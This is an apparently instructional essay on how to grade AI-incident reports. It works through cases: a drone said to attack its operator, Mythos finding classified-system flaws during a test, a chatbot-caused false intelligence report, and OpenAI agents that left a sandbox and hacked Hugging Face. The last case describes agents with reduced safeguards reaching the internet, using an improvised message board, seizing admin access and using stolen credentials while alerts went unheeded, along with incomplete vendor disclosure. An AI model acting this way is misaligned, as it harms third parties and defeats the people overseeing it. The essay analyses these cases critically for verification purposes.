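The same caution applies when one article cites several sources, because they may all rely on the same information. Four officials who learned about an operation from the same internal memo are closer to one source than to four, whereas four who each watched it are separate witnesses.

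### The drone that killed its operator

In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. The society's write-up is the earliest known account. According to the passages in Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’*, Hamilton described a simulation in which an AI-controlled drone had to destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, and a human gave the final go or no-go. In his account, the no-go decisions kept the drone from destroying missiles, so it "attacked the operator in the simulation". When trainers taught it that it would lose points for killing the operator, it destroyed the communication tower the operator used to send it orders.

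The story spread within hours. Channel 4 collected headlines from Vice, Insider and Fox News in a fact-check, and all of them mentioned a simulation. But a tweet quoted in Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) left the simulation out of its text, so only people who read the attached screenshot would learn that nobody had died. Fox's headline also made a smaller change, calling the communication tower a "control tower", and Channel 4 used the same phrase. This wording hid why the drone in Hamilton's account attacked the tower, which was that it carried the orders to stop.

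The Air Force denied running any such simulation. On June 2 the society added a notice to its write-up, saying that Hamilton admitted he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a "thought experiment" from outside the military. He added, "We've never run that experiment", but maintained that the outcome was plausible. Full Fact could not find out who had devised the thought experiment.

Channel 4 considered Hamilton's retraction and the Air Force's denial strong evidence that no simulation took place. Full Fact was more cautious, noting that it could not check every simulation the Air Force or its partners had run. That caution is reasonable, because an air force embarrassed by a real test might also issue a denial, and Hamilton worked for it. But his word had been the only evidence for the simulation, and no log, colleague or contractor supported the claim after he retracted it.

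On the day of the write-up, a fair grade for the simulation story would have been B3, because a well-placed source had described something possible that nobody else had confirmed. It would now be C5. The letter drops because Hamilton, an expert, presented a hypothetical case in his own field as something that had happened, and the number drops because he and his employer both contradict the claim. The first of the five claims fails, so the other four fail too. There is no sign that Hamilton set out to deceive anyone, so the story was not a publicity stunt either.

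The withdrawal is not evidence against the separate claim that a badly designed points system could teach a drone to attack its operator.

### Mythos and the classified systems

On June 11, 2026, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia told a Senate banking committee hearing that an AI tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, head of the National Security Agency (NSA). The tool was Anthropic's Mythos model.

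Twelve days later, an unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a fuller account (Finley, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). Anthropic had worked with US intelligence agencies to test Mythos on highly secure government systems. The model identified some vulnerabilities within hours, but the official warned that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

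Warner said that Mythos broke in, while the official said only that it found weaknesses. The difference matters because a weakness can be found without being exploited. The official did not rule out that Mythos got in, then or later, but the official's account doesn't support Warner's stronger wording. Warner was also passing on what Rudd had reportedly told him.

The retellings went in several directions within two days:

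- Euronews' *Anthropic AI cracked classified US systems within hours, officials say* (2026) turned "identified" into "cracked" and one official into several. The article's web address still has the milder "found flaws", so an editor may have strengthened the headline.
- Fadilpašić (2026), in *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software during testing*, a TechRadar article, appeared under a summary stating that the US government had "confirmed" Mythos's abilities. In fact one anonymous official had spoken, and the NSA had declined to.
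- Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, AP reports* (2026) ran in Pakistan's Express Tribune with a subheading that credited the "broke into" quotation directly to the NSA chief. The senator had disappeared, and a second-hand remark looked like a first-hand one.

Other outlets were careful. The summary in Constantin's (2026) *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* described a red-team test (an authorised attack to look for weaknesses), "not an outside breach". iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US gov systems* noted that it was unclear whether anyone could exploit the flaws immediately.

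By July, some people had heard that Mythos had hacked the NSA. In this version, the agency was the victim rather than the reported source of the remark. Straight Arrow quoted a cyber analyst, Shoshanna Cox, who joked that to reach classified systems with no connection to the internet, Mythos would have to "drive itself to Fort Meade, then find parking". Fort Meade is the NSA's headquarters. This is a good objection to the claim of a remote break-in, but not to the official's account, in which the agencies themselves took part in the test.

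Sceptics also made an error. Straight Arrow presented the episode as another example of AI companies claiming that their products had carried out big hacks, but Anthropic had made no such claim to the Associated Press. The public claims came from a senator and an official, so readers can't discount them in the usual way for the vendor's interest in looking powerful.

The story contains three claims to grade. The first, that Mythos found vulnerabilities in classified systems during a joint test, is a B2. The Associated Press knew the official's identity, though readers don't, and Warner's remark is consistent with the claim. It isn't a 1 because both accounts may come from the same government briefing. The second claim, that Mythos broke into almost all the systems within hours, is a C4 because its only public source is second-hand and the more detailed account doesn't go that far. The third,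 that Mythos hacked the NSA from outside, is an F5 because no one with direct knowledge seems to have claimed it and both original accounts concern a test.

The remaining claims in the list of five are also weaker than the headlines. Nothing in the official's account suggests that Mythos acted without instruction, since the testers had set it to work. Neither speaker reported any harm. As for novelty, the Associated Press mentioned a letter in which more than 100 cybersecurity experts called Anthropic's Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws, but "not uniquely good". The signatories wanted the government to lift restrictions on the models, which gave them a reason to play down how special the models were. Even so, many said they regularly used other models for security audits.

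### The Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN on September 18, 2026, describes events from that spring, during the US war with Iran. An intelligence report had circulated in the US military warning that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program, and the military prepared to intercept the ship. Just before the operation, officials looked into the intelligence report and found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

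Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, summarizes CNN's account. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, whose familiar format apparently made it look like any other. CNN could not determine what the ship was really carrying. The Pentagon and the command's Pacific branch did not respond to CNN's questions.

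CNN was unusually clear about how many people supported each detail. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces the relevant passages, which allow an assessor to grade the claims one at a time:

| Claim | Support in CNN's report | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The military planned to intercept the ship | Four sources | B2 |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two of the four | B2 |
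| Military aircraft were already in the air | One of those two, and one other person | B2 |
| A chatbot had misidentified the cargo | Number of sources not given | B2 |
| The intelligence report was "entirely false" | One source | B3 |
| The episode "almost started a war" | The same source | B6 |

Because the sources are anonymous, the letter has to apply to CNN, which knows who they are. The claim about the chatbot gets a 2, even though the number of sources isn't stated, because it explains why officials called off an operation that was about to begin. The last claim gets a 6 because it concerns something that didn't happen. A boarding might have led to fighting or only to a diplomatic protest, and even a source who knew every detail of the operation could only guess which.

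Official silence changes these grades very little. The Pentagon might refuse to discuss a classified operation whether or not the account was accurate, although officials might well have denied a false story about a near clash with China, as the Air Force denied the drone story.

The weakest claim, that the incident almost started a war, spread furthest. The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* (Ornedo, 2026) carried a summary attributing the remark to "insiders", although it came from one person. It also blamed the defense secretary's AI strategy, while CNN's account concerns one analyst's use of one chatbot. A subheading in TechSpot's *An AI hallucination nearly started a war between the US and China* described the military as nearly attacking a ship that it had planned to board. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board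 a Chinese Ship* added that the ship had continued on its voyage, but gave no source for this. That is a likely enough outcome of a cancelled boarding, but an assessor should not list it as a fact from CNN's sources. In October, Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026) gave the events the date of CNN's report, although they had happened in the spring. Even a short account can keep such details, as a single sentence in *Experts warn of AI warfare risk* (Ruberry, 2026) does by including "reportedly", the spring date and the fact that one source made the remark about war.

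The headlines also gave the AI a larger role than CNN's sources did. An analyst asked the chatbot a question and circulated its answer, and officers prepared an operation based on it. The sources did not claim that the AI acted without instruction. There is also little support for calling the incident new, since TechSpot noted that US officials told CNN the military had run into chatbot errors before. The sources' account supports a near miss caused partly by an AI's mistake and partly by people's failure to check it. Officials stopped the operation by tracing the report to its source.

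### Credulity on both sides

The drone story suited people who fear that AI will turn on its operators, while the ship story suited people who think such fears are a distraction. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026), an article in The Intercept, appeared with a summary contrasting the tech world's "imaginary doomsday scenarios" with "a very real one". In a Guardian op-ed quoted by Slashdot, the AI critics Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender set the episode against "fictional superintelligent machines" and wrote that it "almost got us to armageddon". They rightly told readers that no other major outlet had verified CNN's report, but their conclusion still depends on the claim that deserves a 6.

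Their point may still be right. Armed forces can do great damage by trusting unreliable software, even if no superintelligence is involved. The ship story gives some support to that argument, but not to the further idea that AI systems acting on their own are imaginary, because a chatbot's mistake about a cargo has no bearing on whether an agent can escape from a sandbox. The Hugging Face intrusion is better evidence on that question, and it is also better documented. Someone who dismisses the intrusion as marketing but accepts the ship story in full is holding the two to different standards of proof.

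An assessor can test for this by keeping the evidence the same and changing the conclusion. Suppose four anonymous sources had told CNN that an AI agent escaped from a military laboratory and nearly caused an armed clash. Suppose also that the Pentagon had not responded and no other outlet had confirmed the story. An assessor who would give that story a 4 should not give the ship story a 2 without pointing to a difference in the evidence, such as how often each kind of event has happened before.

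The assessor's entry on the ship should also record what evidence would change it. A second news organisation with its own sources, or sworn testimony to Congress from someone involved in the operation, would raise the rating for the planned interception to a 1. If a copy of the analyst's report showed that the claim about nuclear components did not come from the chatbot, that rating would stay the same, but the AI would no longer be central to the story.

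## Weighing what the AI company says

Reports of an AI incident often trace back to a statement by the vendor. The vendor usually knows more about the event than anyone else and has more to gain or lose from how the public understands it. OpenAI's statement of July 21, 2026, admitting that its models had broken into Hugging Face, is a useful practice case because people read it in opposite ways and OpenAI later published enough to show what it had left out.

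### What a vendor gains and loses

A model that can break into a company's systems can also help customers find weaknesses in their own, so a frightening incident also advertises the model. Alongside its admission on July 21, OpenAI published a chart of how well AI models perform in long hacking exercises, announced that it had given Hugging Face special access to its models, and encouraged other security teams to apply for the same access. According to Startmag's *Has OpenAI really lost control of its AI?*, OpenAI sells these abilities through programs such as Daybreak.

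AI companies accuse each other of exploiting fear. In April 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Anthropic was using "fear-based marketing" to promote its Mythos model. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* quotes him comparing this to a company announcing that it has built a bomb, then offering to sell people a shelter for $100 million. He also granted that some of the safety concerns were real. Anthropic is a competitor, which is a reason to discount his remark, but three months later critics made much the same charge against Altman.

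The suspicion goes back at least to 2019. That February OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write passable paragraphs of text, and withheld the full version, saying people might use it to produce spam and fake news. Some researchers accused the company of exaggerating the danger for publicity. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, by which time it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This history is some reason to discount a vendor's predictions about what its models might do, but less reason to doubt the July 2026 statement. The GPT-2 warning was a forecast about a model that outsiders could not test. In the July statement, OpenAI admitted to a past event that had left records on another company's computers.

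Such an admission can have serious legal and political consequences. In the week of OpenAI's statement, two members of Congress proposed a law requiring companies that build the strongest AI models to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, as Straight Arrow reported. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company on August 24, according to CNN's *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack* (2026). California opened a formal investigation and issued its own subpoena at the end of September, which it announced in the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* mentions reports that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to step up a probe of OpenAI and other developers. California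 sued on November 16, accusing OpenAI of stonewalling its investigations and endangering public and private computer systems, according to Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026).

OpenAI's claims could also work against it under its own rules. Casey Newton, who writes Platformer, pointed out that the company's safety policy defines a "critical" level of hacking ability and commits OpenAI to halting further development of any model that reaches it until suitable safeguards are in place. The attack seemed to Newton to fit the definition. If so, the more impressive OpenAI made its models sound, the harder it would be to justify continuing to develop them. But OpenAI wrote the policy and decides how to apply it, and it didn't respond when Newton asked whether the models had reached the critical level.

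An assessor has to be careful about using later consequences to interpret an earlier statement. Nobody at OpenAI knew in July that California would sue in November, so the lawsuit can't have influenced the statement's wording. But an investigation was foreseeable, because Hugging Face had already announced that it had gone to law enforcement.

A frightening detail can serve the company as both an advertisement and an excuse. If the model was extraordinarily capable, the company looks advanced and its staff look unlucky rather than careless. An assessor should therefore not assume that a detail is true because it sounds bad. The details that most damage the company are often dull, such as an alert that someone looked at and dismissed.

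### Cost, checks and omissions

Because a single statement can contain both admissions and boasts, it helps to take it sentence by sentence and ask whether each claim costs the speaker anything, whether someone else can check it, and what it omits. Here are five claims from July 21:

| What OpenAI claimed | Cost to OpenAI | Who could check it | What it omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its models broke into Hugging Face | High, because it invites investigations and lawsuits | Hugging Face, from its own logs | The number of agents |
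| It had reduced the models' safeguards for the test | Moderate, because it admits a risky choice but also explains the failure | Regulators with a subpoena | Who approved the choice |
| The test ran in a "highly isolated environment" | None | At first, only OpenAI | Agents had already reached the internet from the same research systems in May |
| Its security team discovered the activity internally | None | Hugging Face, in part, from the date OpenAI got in touch | Two earlier alerts |
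| The incident was "unprecedented" | Little | Other AI developers | Earlier break-ins by agents within OpenAI's own systems |

People are less likely to make a false claim if it would hurt them, so a damaging admission is usually more credible. But the damage should be measured against what would have happened if the company had stayed silent, and for OpenAI that difference was smaller than it looks. By July 20, OpenAI and Hugging Face had compared notes and found the same stolen credentials in both investigations. According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face had also come across the name of an OpenAI server. If OpenAI had kept quiet, Hugging Face would probably have named it within days, and OpenAI would have been accused of concealment as well. The admission is therefore very credible, but it is only weak evidence that OpenAI is candid when nobody else has the evidence. In *Unreleased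 OpenAI Models Autonomously Hack HuggingFace*, Linch similarly inferred that there may be other serious incidents the public hasn't heard about, because OpenAI disclosed this one only after Hugging Face did.

A better sign of candour came a week later. In its July 28 update, OpenAI disclosed that its models had also used exposed credentials to get into "a few accounts" during tests unrelated to the attack on Hugging Face. "A few" is vague, but the company was adding to its own list of intrusions, which a firm interested only in managing the story would have had little reason to do.

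Checking a claim requires someone who has the evidence and would speak up if it were false. OpenAI's use of the word "unprecedented" quickly failed this kind of check. Haggstrom reports in *Going rogue* that Anthropic soon admitted to three incidents of its own in which a model under test had reached the internet and hacked a third party, the earliest in April. OpenAI may not have known about these when it chose the word, and it could still argue that nothing on the same scale had happened before. Still, "the first we know of" would have been safer and almost as newsworthy.

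Omissions are the hardest thing to assess on the day, because a reader can't see them. The technical report makes it possible to compare the July 21 statement with what some OpenAI employees had known for weeks:

- **Around May 26** an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- **On June 27** a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to the same hacking test that later led to the Hugging Face attack, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it.
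- **On July 5** a second alert led investigators to discover that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service. OpenAI took the service offline and tightened its controls, then resumed hacking tests on July 7.

The July 21 statement mentioned none of this and gave the impression of a sudden failure that the security team caught. By the end of August, the public could see that there had been a series of warnings, each of which OpenAI treated as a smaller problem than it was. OpenAI accepts in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

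This doesn't prove that OpenAI hid the warnings. According to the report, in early July the leaders in charge of incident response had not grasped the significance of the message board, and whoever drafted the statement two weeks later may not have known about the May observation. Lawyers may also have advised against volunteering anything that a plaintiff could use. An assessor usually can't tell these reasons apart and doesn't need to, but can check whether everything omitted would have made the vendor look worse. If so, the vendor's next statement probably has similar gaps.

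People tend to fill such gaps with guesses. OpenAI gave no number of agents in July, and in late August the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasted the new figure with the "one or two agents" previously believed responsible. What a vendor declines to discuss also matters. Forlini reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided questions about the incident at a press event on July 23 because the investigation was still under way, which was a fair answer two days after the disclosure. The FBI declined to comment when reporters asked whether OpenAI had told federal authorities, and OpenAI had not replied to the question by the time Combs published *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*. An assessor should list such unanswered questions and return to them when the vendor publishes more.

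Outside reviews can also leave gaps when the company limits what reviewers may examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked its two outside reviewers to cover only July 7 to 13. All three warnings above came before July 7, so the public knows about them mainly from OpenAI.

### What the critics said

The July 21 statement was titled "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, objected to the idea of a partnership. She wrote in a LinkedIn post, which Combs quotes, that Hugging Face had found someone using bots to break into its systems and that it turned out to be OpenAI. She called the announcement "a masterclass in branding and marketing" and thought it underplayed what the company had done. She had expected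 that somebody might go to prison, but the press was instead discussing what the models could do.

Marcus Hutchins made a similar complaint. If he had committed felony hacking, he wrote, lawyers, not marketers, would have drafted his press release. He told Straight Arrow that the real story was that OpenAI had reduced the models' guardrails, run them in a badly built sandbox and failed to watch them closely enough to intervene. Johannes Klingebiel, the media researcher, summarized the company's message as "it went rogue, so it's not us to blame, it's the model".

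Luciano Floridi, a philosopher who directs Yale's Digital Ethics Center, compared OpenAI to a cook who loosens the lid of a food processor, turns it to full speed and then issues a solemn statement about the soup on the ceiling. In the passages that Startmag quotes, he objected to words such as "escaped", "gone rogue" and "hyper-focused" because they shift responsibility from the people who chose the settings to the machine. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for AI regulation, similarly told Combs that nobody would marvel at a company's chemical if it ate through its container and reached the neighbours.

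The words "rogue" and "escaped" came from the press, and OpenAI used neither in its July 21 statement. It did use "hyperfocused", and the critics are right about the grammar. In OpenAI's account of the break-in, the models do nearly everything: they "identified", "exploited", "inferred" and "searched". The company's own decisions appear separately, in a flat description of how it runs such tests. OpenAI disclosed that it had switched off safeguards, so a careful reader could work out that people had made risky choices, but it didn't present those choices as the cause.

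### What their opponents said

The replies mostly addressed a stronger claim, that the whole incident was a stunt. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, wrote that some people will believe anything if it sounds cynical enough. He imagined the sales pitch as "Our product sometimes goes out of control and commits multiple felonies". John David Pressman, who writes about AI, argued that anyone who calls the incident a stunt must believe either that Hugging Face lied to the police or that OpenAI thought it good business to give another company grounds for a criminal complaint against it. Weiß (2026), in *Natürlich war es kein PR-Stunt* ("Of course it wasn't a PR stunt"), quotes both posts with approval.

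Newton made a similar argument. He said that OpenAI had lost control of its models, that they had hacked one of its partners, that the company had taken days to notice, and that law enforcement was involved. He also told readers that his fiancé works at Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI but also benefits when people take AI's capabilities seriously.

Hugging Face described the break-in five days before OpenAI did and didn't name a culprit. Alderson argues in *The first known runaway AI agent* that this would be an odd way to open a joint publicity campaign. Hugging Face also used its disclosure, for its own reasons, to praise openly downloadable models, which compete with OpenAI's products.

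Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* argues that a firm would not invent an incident that forced it to pause training, as Altman said this one had. The blogger promised to "eat crow" if OpenAI turned out to have needed to rearrange its chips anyway. According to the later technical report, on July 25 OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model that had led the attack, along with models derived from it. That is a real sacrifice, but a smaller one than halting all training, and OpenAI had never planned to sell the model. The public also has only OpenAI's word that the pause happened. The pause is some evidence against a stunt, though I expect most of the persuasive evidence to come from Hugging Face's records.

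### Where the two sides talk past each other

Some people did believe the PR stunt theory that Miles and Pressman attacked. Hedvig Kjellström, a Swedish robotics professor, suggested in a newspaper interview that the incident might have been a PR stunt. Haggstrom criticised her for this, then heard from an academic computer scientist who defended her view. Newton received similar messages on the social network Bluesky, and Alderson had the impression that most commentators thought the incident was marketing.

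The best-known critics accepted that the break-in was real. Hutchins's complaint about recklessness makes sense only if it happened, and so does Gebru's remark about prison. Floridi granted that the episode was significant as engineering, and wrote that the engineering "matters much more than the ghost story". These critics disagreed with OpenAI about blame. The fact that Hugging Face went to the police is a good answer to Kjellström, but it doesn't answer Gebru's argument, which relies on the same fact.

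Miles's argument is also limited because it explains only why a company would not invent a crime and confess to it. Once the break-in had happened and Hugging Face had the evidence, OpenAI could only decide how to describe the event, and flattering wording had little downside. Newton acknowledged a "slightly stronger version" of the marketing argument, in which OpenAI benefits from presenting a security failure as proof of its models' power, but doubted that the benefit outweighed the risk of a model nobody can control. This comparison is wrong because OpenAI bore that risk however it described the event.

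The talk of felonies may also be too strong. Hutchins told Straight Arrow that the law on hacking by AI is unclear and that the offence depends on knowingly breaking in. So OpenAI could have admitted what its models did without necessarily admitting to a crime, and its lawyers may have thought the statement safer than Miles and Pressman assumed.

Blaming the people who ran the test, as the critics do, doesn't make the models less capable. OpenAI's agents still had to find flaws that nobody had reported before and then get into a second company's systems. The journalist Luca De Biase, whom Startmag also quotes, asked whether the agents got out because they were powerful or because the sandbox was weak. The evidence suggests both. They used a previously unknown flaw, which OpenAI says the software's maker has since reproduced. Yet Alderson points out that this type of software was designed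 to manage downloads, not to hold back an attacker, so a flaw in it is less surprising than it sounds. OpenAI had also seen agents take over the same service days earlier.

Newton's position allows for this. He wrote that AI labs are responsible for how their models behave and do not fully control them, and he thought the attack demonstrated both. Haggstrom made a similar argument in reply to Oli Buckley, a cybersecurity professor who had told the website Live Science that the models did not develop an agenda of their own. Haggstrom accepted the facts but was not reassured, because writers on AI risk have long worried about systems that pursue an assigned goal too relentlessly.

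An assessor can record these as separate findings. Nearly everyone who studied the case agreed that the break-in was real and that OpenAI was responsible for it. They disagreed about how much of it was due to the models' ability and how much to poor supervision, which an assessor can't determine from the wording of a press release.

### Bayes' rule with three explanations

Bayes' rule is a way to calculate how much a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. The assessor lists the possible explanations and gives each a prior, which is its probability before the evidence, and a likelihood, which is how probable the evidence would be if that explanation were true. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives each explanation a score, and dividing that score by the total of the scores gives the explanation's new probability.

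Suppose an assessor considers three explanations of the July 21 statement: OpenAI staged or invented the incident, described a real incident in a slanted way, or described a real incident plainly. **The figures that follow are illustrative.** They don't come from any survey or database, and readers should replace them with their own.

The assessor starts with probabilities of 10% for staged, 60% for slanted and 30% for plain. Slanted gets the highest probability because the assessor believes that companies in general seldom describe their failures neutrally. Memories of GPT-2 should inform this starting estimate.

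The first piece of evidence is that Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and reported it to law enforcement. If the incident was real, the assessor puts the chance of Hugging Face doing this at 50%, since many victims keep quiet or wait. That estimate is the same whether OpenAI's later statement was slanted or plain, because Hugging Face acted first. If the incident was staged, the assessor puts the chance at only 5%, because Hugging Face would have had to join in the deception and risk lying to the police.

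The scores are 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005 for staged, 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.30 for slanted and 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.15 for plain. They add up to 0.455. Dividing each by that total gives about 1%, 66% and 33%.

The second piece of evidence is the statement's promotional wording. The assessor would expect such wording 90% of the time from a company that had staged an incident, 60% of the time in a slanted account and 20% of the time in a plain one, since habits of corporate writing creep in even when nobody intends them to. The probabilities from the first step now serve as the priors:

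| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood of the early report | Probability after the report | Likelihood of promotional wording | Probability after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged or invented | 10% | 0.05 | 1% | 0.9 | 2% |
| Real but slanted | 60% | 0.5 | 66% | 0.6 | 84% |
| Real and plainly told | 30% | 0.5 | 33% | 0.2 | 14% |

The promotional wording raises the probability that the incident was staged from roughly 1% to only 2%. Its main effect is to shift belief from a plain account to a slanted one, because such wording is three times as likely in a slanted account as in a plain one. It is only one and a half times as likely in a staged incident as in a slanted account, so it does little to separate those two. Someone who notices the marketing and concludes that the break-in never happened has mistaken strong evidence of slant for strong evidence of staging.

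### Changing the assumptions

Since the priors are guesses, the assessor should try others and see which conclusions survive. The likelihoods here are the same as before:

| Starting view | Priors (staged, slanted, plain) | After both pieces of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10%, 60%, 30% | 2%, 84%, 14% |
| Suspicious of the incident | 50%, 30%, 20% | 17%, 68%, 15% |
| Trusting | 2%, 28%, 70% | 1%, 54%, 45% |
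| Very trusting | 1%, 9%, 90% | under 1%, 23%, 77% |

The probability of staging falls in every row. Even someone who gave staging a 50% chance beforehand should end up at about one in six. To finish above 50%, a person who otherwise thinks a slanted account twice as likely as a plain one would have to start at about 84%, which is close to having decided already. The conclusion that the statement is slanted is less certain, because a very trusting reader can look at the same wording and still think it was probably plain. Two people who disagree about slant may therefore just differ in how much they trust corporate statements in general. Looking for omissions would help them more than arguing about adjectives.

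The likelihoods are worth varying too, especially the 5%. The FBI declined to comment, so the public has only Hugging Face's word that it contacted law enforcement. If the assessor raises the 5% to 25% to allow for the possibility that this claim is false, the original priors give about 10% for staged, 77% for slanted and 13% for plain. Staging is then five times as likely as in the first calculation but still improbable.

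The 5% doesn't fit one version of the stunt theory, in which OpenAI deliberately let its agents attack Hugging Face without telling the company about the plan. Hugging Face would then have been a real victim and would have reported the break-in as readily as after an accident. This version should have its own row in the table, with a very low prior, because OpenAI would have been knowingly responsible for the kind of break-in that Hutchins said the law punishes. If it is given 1 percentage point of the original 10% for staging, its final probability is about 2%.

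As with articles that repeat one press release, the assessor must not count the same evidence twice. The example therefore treats Hugging Face's public disclosure and its report to law enforcement as one piece of evidence. It leaves out the posts by Gebru, Hutchins and Floridi because they were reacting to wording already counted. The admissions in OpenAI's technical report are new evidence, so an assessor updating the calculation in late August could add them.

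The calculation also depends heavily on whether there was an outside victim. Suppose a vendor announces, in equally promotional language, that one of its models misbehaved in its own laboratory and affected nobody else. With the original priors and only the wording as evidence, the probability that the incident was staged or invented rises from 10% to about 18%. That is still far from likely, but it is more than eight times the figure for the Hugging Face case, and the victim's report accounts for the entire difference.

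## Weighing what victims, security firms and campaigners say

In the worked example above, the victim's report was the strongest evidence that the incident was not staged. It deserves that much weight only if the victim could know what it reported and had no strong reason to distort it. The same conditions apply to security firms that announce new kinds of attack and to campaigners who publish alarming demonstrations.

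### What a victim can know

A company that suffers a break-in is often a better witness than the vendor to what the intruder did, because it can usually see the damage directly. Its logs record which accounts the intruder used, which files they opened and when, and its engineers can check whether anyone altered its products.

The victim can infer from the speed and number of the commands that no person was typing them, but not which model sent them or whether a person had chosen the target.

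AI attackers can also leave misleading traces. In a warning published by SANS, a security training organisation, a co-author of a post-mortem on the Hugging Face attack said that an agent can fabricate large amounts of evidence by accident. Investigators may then reconstruct a route that the model hallucinated. Hugging Face used AI agents to separate real damage from decoy activity in its logs, which could have introduced further errors.

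Victims may have reasons to exaggerate, but shame and the fear of lawsuits also give them reasons to keep quiet. Helen Toner pointed out in Fortune (2026) that the public learned of the July intrusion only because both companies chose to disclose it, and that no current policy on advanced AI models would have required them to. Netskope's *When the Attacker Is Your Own Model*, a security vendor's blog post, similarly calls fast and honest disclosure "still the exception". The victims the public hears from are therefore not a typical sample.

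A victim that decides to speak has a reason to blame an unprecedented AI attacker, because customers will more readily forgive a company for failing to stop a new kind of attacker than for leaving a familiar weakness open. An assessor should therefore expect victims to understate the damage and overstate the attacker's abilities, and should look for separate evidence of each.

### Hugging Face as a witness

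Hugging Face's July 16 disclosure fits this pattern in places. It described access to "a limited set of internal datasets" and "several credentials". According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the company later reported that the agents had reached an internal database, production clusters and a stored secret containing 136 keys, and had gained write as well as read access. Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 operations against its stores of credentials and keys, and the company found no unauthorised change in the software it ships. So the first description of the damage was mild, but the most important assurance for users, that the attack had not spread to them through Hugging Face's software, held up.

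The company was less restrained in describing the attacker. It called the intrusion different from anything it had handled before and said it involved "tens of thousands of automated actions", although the log it described in the same sentence held just over 17,000 events. The log may not have captured every action. Axios repeated only the larger figure.

Outside researchers were less impressed and thought the attack was noisy, old-school and stoppable, according to *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026). Hugging Face's own list of repairs partly supports their view. The company closed two flaws in how it processed datasets, and it changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes, "any day of the week". The break-in happened over a weekend. Hugging Face didn't say that a weekend alert had gone unanswered, but the change suggests that its response had been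 too slow. It would have had little reason to mention this change if it only wanted an excuse.

The timing of Hugging Face's disclosure makes it more credible, because the company didn't yet know whose agents had attacked it and so could not have been shaping its account to help or embarrass OpenAI. Its report to law enforcement, which the worked example already counts, also supports its account. Hugging Face published details that the culprit's records might have contradicted, and when OpenAI came forward, OpenAI's evidence matched them.

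After July 21, Hugging Face had more at stake. It was working with OpenAI on the investigation and had accepted special access to OpenAI's models. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, met OpenAI's executives and asked for $100 million worth of computing resources to help build cyber defences. He argued that an "unprecedented event" deserved an "unprecedented response". On August 2, CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack* (2026) quoted him calling the incident "very weird and unprecedented". He may well have been right, but his request for $100 million gave him a reason to call it unprecedented, so his description deserves less weight than the logs.

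Delangue also asked OpenAI to release the details of the hack so that others in the industry could study them. Those details could embarrass OpenAI, so the request is hard to reconcile with the idea that the two companies were running a friendly publicity campaign. It also shows how limited a victim's knowledge can be, since nine days after its own disclosure Hugging Face still wanted information that only OpenAI could release.

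### The argument for open models

Hugging Face's business depends on open models, which anyone can download and run, and it used the disclosure to argue for them. When its staff asked commercial models to help analyse the attack, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the filters couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, on their own computers. They advised other companies to have such a model ready, but said they were not arguing against safeguards on commercial models.

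The advice suited the company, but the story behind it is specific, and the providers could have contradicted it from their own records. An assessor can reasonably accept that the filters blocked the requests but give less weight to the broader lesson, though many readers accepted both. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, thought the incident was the strongest case yet that unequal access to models was hurting software security.

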